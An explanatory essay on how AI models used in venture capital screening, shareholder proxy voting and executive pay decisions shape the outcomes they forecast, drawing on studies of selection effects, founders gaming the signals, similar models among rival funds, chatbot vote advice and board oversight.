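A fund that acts on its forecasts changes the results it will later use to judge them. Its money helps the startups it picks, founders learn what scores well in its model, and rival funds may start using a similar model. Shareholders and boards that use AI to decide on votes or pay face the same problems.

### Startups that succeed because someone picked them

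Suppose 200 startups are equally good, and half of them would survive for five years without funding. A model gives high scores to the 100 in Boston, for no good reason, and a fund backs them all. If the money raises their survival rate to 70%, then 70 of the model's picks will survive compared with 50 of the others, and the model will seem to have found a useful pattern. Retraining the model on these results would make it favour Boston even more.

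Real data has the same ambiguity. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, describes a random sample of American startups in which the 0.64% with venture capital accounted for 13% of the jobs. We can't tell from these figures alone how many of those jobs the funding created.

There is better evidence that a ranking can affect the later results of the people it ranks. *Forbes* magazine's Midas List ranks the top 100 venture capitalists each year. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) compared investors who barely made the list with those who barely missed it. Over the next few years, making the list led to about 0.13 more successful investments per person, an increase of roughly 10%. Companies the listed investors had already backed did no better, so the list probably got them into better deals without improving their judgment. The comparison is approximate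 because Jackson and Strebulaev had to reconstruct the ranking, and their version correctly predicted only about 60% of the American investors on the actual list.

### Founders learn what the model rewards

For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026), Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 people at venture firms that use AI heavily. These firms' systems look for promising startups by tracking hiring, web traffic, product launches and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A founder who knows about the system can advertise jobs that don't exist or pay for web traffic to look promising, which makes the data less useful for judging the business.

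Generative AI also helps less qualified people write like experts. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) cites research which found that this made screening 4% to 9% less accurate.

Founders could change the business itself as well as the pitch. In *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, Mazet Sonilhac asks whether AI screening will lead founders to start more companies that resemble past ones. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but it would matter more than polished pitches because it would change which products exist.

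### When rivals have the same model

Suppose a startup has a 10% chance of being worth $200 million and will otherwise be worth nothing, so its expected value is $20 million. If only one fund has a model that predicts this, it might invest at a valuation of $10 million and expect to double its money. If five funds have the same model, they will bid the valuation up towards $20 million. The forecast is as accurate as before, but most of the expected profit now goes to the founders.

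Hellmann and colleagues expect something like this because the firms' AI tools rely mostly on widely available information. The tools should therefore become more alike, and founders should gain bargaining power. Interviewees already describe slow firms missing out on fast-moving deals. The levelling-off that Bissoto found after about 2015 would fit this account, though it could have other explanations.

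### What changed when venture firms adopted these tools

Back-tests can't reveal any of these effects, because nobody acted on the forecasts. *Data-driven Investors* (Bonelli, 2023) studied what venture firms did after they began screening startups with machine learning and similar tools. It compared each startup's business description with those of earlier venture-backed startups in the same industry. A high "backward similarity" means that earlier startups have already tried something similar.

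After adopting the tools, firms put a larger share of their investments into familiar kinds of business. They got better at choosing startups that would survive and raise more money, but only among the familiar kinds. They also became less likely to back companies that went public or produced highly cited patents. These results are what one would expect from a model trained on past data, and they give some support to the argument that such data is a poor guide to new strategies.

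Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in many ways, so Bonelli looked for an outside event that pushed some firms to adopt it. He explains in an interview for HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* that he used the launch of Amazon's cloud computing service. Cheap computing made it easier to start software and web companies, so investors in those industries suddenly had many more startups to look at and a stronger reason to automate screening.

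This is good evidence of causation only if cloud computing changed investors' choices through automation alone. But it might also have filled these industries with similar low-cost startups, in which case investors would have backed more look-alikes even without AI.

Losing a few big winners can cancel out the benefit of avoiding many failures. Jackson and Strebulaev estimate that the top 5% of venture capitalists made about 90% of the net profits in their data. Here is an invented fund that makes 100 investments of $1 million each:

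| Outcome | Before adopting AI | After adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | 60 | 45 |
| Returns $2 million | 35 | 51 |
| Returns $40 million | 5 | 4 |
| Total returned | $270 million | $262 million |

The share of investments that make money rises from 40% to 55%, but the fund earns slightly less. The pattern Bonelli found could therefore hurt the funds as well as innovation, depending on how many big winners the funds miss.

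### Looking beyond the usual contacts

Venture capitalists find most of their deals through people they know, so they may never hear about a good startup in a town where they know nobody. In *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists*, Crumling (2024) tested whether data tools widen the search. Of the 927 American venture firms she studied from 2010 to 2022, 59 counted as data-driven, a label she applied once a firm had hired its first data scientist to help find or screen startups.

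After that first hire, firms made about 15% more investments a year outside the main centres in California, New York and Massachusetts, which is only about half an extra investment a year. That includes 0.15 extra investments in places with very little venture capital, where the number rose by about 60%.

The data-driven firms were also bigger, with an average of 23 employees compared with 9, and growing firms might invest more widely anyway. To check this, Crumling looked at similar firms that had hired a venture partner, someone who helps find deals. These firms also invested more, but mostly in the usual centres, so the tools probably did widen the search.

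The data-driven firms' investments outside the centres failed more often than those inside, but they were also more likely to go public or reach a $1 billion valuation. In a later summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), Crumling also counts investments outside a firm's usual industry. He reports the advantage in big successes only among startups that survived the early funding rounds, and investors don't know which startups those will be when they choose them.

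The summary also reports that venture activity in a quiet region rose by roughly 10% to 30% after a data-driven firm first invested there. Crumling suggests the investment drew other investors' attention to the region. If so, the region's growth would be weaker evidence of the predictive skill of a model that forecast it, because acting on the forecast helped cause the growth.

Bonelli's and Crumling's results can both be right. A Californian investor may not know of an accounting-software startup in Ohio that resembles hundreds of earlier companies. A data-driven firm could find its best investments outside the usual centres while backing fewer companies overall that later become very large than it used to.

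### Do data-driven funds earn more?

The largest claimed improvements come from the companies themselves. AIwire's *How Hambrecht Uses Machine Learning to Up its Venture Hit Rate 3X* (2019) reports one investment firm's claim that it tripled its share of successful picks. But a higher hit rate doesn't guarantee a higher return, as the example of the invented fund above shows.

Academic evidence is more modest. *Data-Driven Venture Capital (DDVC)* (2021) compared matched portfolios of startups from data-driven and other firms, and found that adopting a data-driven strategy tended to increase the number of successful exits, which doesn't show how much money those exits made. Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022) describes Diag Davenport's estimate, based on past choices, that investors could earn 10% more by relying less on impressions and more on data.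 No fund earned the extra 10% in practice.

*Artificial Intelligence in Venture Capital* (2025), a survey of European venture capitalists, found that AI shortened the checks investors make before a deal, but its evidence on long-term results was inconclusive. Retterath, a venture capitalist and leading advocate of data-driven investing, concedes in *Understanding the data-driven VC landscape* that the return on such tools is hard to measure because results take so long.

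None of this evidence comes from audited fund returns. The most useful figure would be the cash a fund had paid its investors after fees, compared with other funds that started in the same year. Even careful accounts of a young fund are largely estimates. Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, give figures for a British fund manager that invested £272.5 million from 2015 to 2026. Its holdings and proceeds add up to £417.2 million, or 1.53 times the money invested, but only £46.4 million of that is cash from completed sales, and the rest is the estimated value of companies it still holds.

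### Shareholder votes with AI advice

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm replaced proxy advisors with an internal AI system, Proxy IQ, for its votes at American companies, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited by Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*. The system analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives portfolio managers recommendations.

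Smaller investors probably can't afford such a system and may ask an ordinary chatbot instead. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati asked four chatbots how to vote in board elections from 2023 to 2025 in which an activist investor had put up rival candidates. The chatbots fully backed management 37% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the proxy advisor ISS. Management won 59% of the contests.

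The same chatbot also changed its recommendation at least once in 38% of the contests when the researchers repeated their questions at different times and places. An investor who asks only once would not see this inconsistency. The chatbots rarely mentioned excessive executive pay as a reason to support an activist, so these results provide little guidance on how they would judge a pay plan.

The most common reason the chatbots gave for their choice was that ISS or its rival Glass Lewis had recommended it. Investors who replace proxy advisors with chatbots may therefore still get much of the same advice second-hand. If enough investors did this, the proxy advisors might lose the income that pays for the original analysis.

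Companies have a reason to start writing for AI readers, because press releases made up nearly a third of the sources that the chatbots cited, while leading news outlets made up 6%. Estin and colleagues, who work for a communications consultancy, suggest studying whether companies should issue more press releases during a contest to "flood the zone". Extra press releases wouldn't affect Bakker and colleagues' voting program, because it doesn't read any text.

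### When the chief executive can ask AI instead of the board

The Conference Board's *Artificial Intelligence for Executive Compensation* reports that AI already supports the work of compensation committees, the groups of board members who set executive pay. But all the specialists interviewed for the report said that the subjectivity of pay decisions makes AI harder to use.

Ferreira and Li focus more on what happens when the chief executive uses AI. In their model, the executive finds a possible deal and has to work out whether it is worth doing. The difficulty of this problem and the executive's knowledge are random numbers between 0 and 1, and nobody knows either in advance. If the executive's knowledge at least matches the difficulty, the executive solves the problem and the company gains 1. Otherwise the executive can ask the board. The board can solve any problem, but helping distracts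 it from other duties, so the expected gain is 1 − η, where η is the loss from the distraction.

When a chief executive asks for help, it suggests that the executive isn't very able, which makes the board more likely to look for a replacement. If the board always replaced the executive when a better one was available, the executive would hide problems. Shareholders therefore want a fairly friendly board that sometimes keeps the executive anyway.

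The executive can also ask an AI for help in private. An AI that can solve problems up to difficulty √κ will solve a share κ of the problems the executive can't. For example, if it can solve problems up to difficulty 0.5, it will solve a quarter of them.

In a simplified example, solving the problem earns the executive $1 million, losing the job costs them $2 million, and the board's help works 90% of the time. Without AI, an executive who keeps quiet earns nothing, so asking the board for help is worthwhile if the risk of dismissal is below 45%. With AI, keeping quiet is worth $250,000 on average, so the risk has to be below 32.5%. The board therefore has to become more forgiving if it wants to keep hearing about problems.

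As a result, fewer chief executives lose their jobs, and companies can pay them less because the job is safer. The executives are no better off, and the companies keep poor performers more often.

AI can also make chief executives better at solving problems themselves, much as a spreadsheet does. This raises the company's value, but the model still predicts friendlier boards and lower pay. A more productive executive needs less pay to make an effort, and one with less pay at stake has less reason to ask for help. Giving directors AI too would reduce these effects, but would reverse them only if it helped directors much more than it helped executives.

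These predictions are theoretical, and nobody has yet tested them on real boards. The model assumes that a company can't see or prevent its chief executive's use of AI, which seems realistic. It also assumes that directors are very good at solving the company's problems, which is more doubtful. If an AI gives better advice than the directors, the company loses little when the executive doesn't consult the board.

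Researchers could test the theory by checking whether dismissals and pay fall more at companies whose chief executives use AI heavily. If dismissals fall, programs trained on earlier years will overestimate the risk that a board will fire its chief executive.

### Ranking, screening and rejecting

A fund can use a model to rank startups, screen out those below some score, or reject them for good. Ranking is the safest choice when people have time to read most of the list, because a bad score only moves a startup further down. Many funds don't have that time. Hellmann and colleagues describe one firm that gets about 1,000 leads a week and whose system cuts them to a few dozen.

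Tang and Carson's system, DealsFlow, shows how a fund might guard against flattering pitches. A language model scores each application in six categories, such as founders and market. If no outside source supports a high score in a factual category, the program caps that score (at 78 out of 100 for an early-stage startup). The model then does a second check, which can lower scores but not raise them. The system can reject an application automatically, but only a person can approve an investment.

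On 142 investments at least three years old, the system's scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with how much each investment had gained or lost, compared with 0.38 for a language model without these safeguards. Hindsight probably improved the system's result, because it could search today's web. It found outside support for 64% of the factual categories for companies that had more than doubled in value, but only 38% for companies the fund had written off. The test also covers only companies the fund had already chosen, not the applications the system usually scores.

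A rule that AI may reject but never approve is cautious for a bank making loans but makes less sense for a venture fund. A fund can lose only the money it put into a bad investment, but if it wrongly rejects a startup, it can miss its one huge success and may never notice. In a trial on 20 new applications, analysts had to correct 70% of DealsFlow's reports, but nobody would correct the report on a startup that the system had rejected automatically.

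Automatic rejection is easier to defend when it depends on a fact that people can check, such as whether a company has closed. In other cases, a fund could have people read some of the applications that scored badly. DealsFlow cut analysts' time per application from 45 minutes to 19, so the time saved on ten applications is enough to read five or six more the old way.

Unusual startups need more protection than a random sample gives them, because a model trained on past companies has the least relevant data for scoring them. A fund could use a measure like Bonelli's to find the tenth of applicants least similar to earlier companies, and have people read all of those applications whatever their scores. It could also reserve a few investments a year for these startups. These investments will probably fail more often than the others, so a fund that judges them by their survival rate will be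 tempted to stop making them too soon.

### Who answers for the decision

People still make the final decision at the firms that Hellmann and colleagues studied, partly because the investors who supply a fund's money require a human to sign off. But at one firm, partners look directly at only the top 5% to 7% of teams, so they sign off without reviewing the startups that the model removed. Someone at the firm should also be responsible for setting the cut-off score and checking the startups that fall below it.

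DealsFlow requires anyone who overrules it to write a reason, which it stores with the person's name and the time. Overruling it is therefore more work than agreeing, which could push busy people towards agreeing. A fund could avoid this by asking for a short reason for every decision, preferably before the person sees the model's score.

A board that uses AI to design a pay plan should likewise write down what it expects the plan to change and why a cheaper one wouldn't be enough. This is close to the question that McCormick found Tesla's board had never asked.
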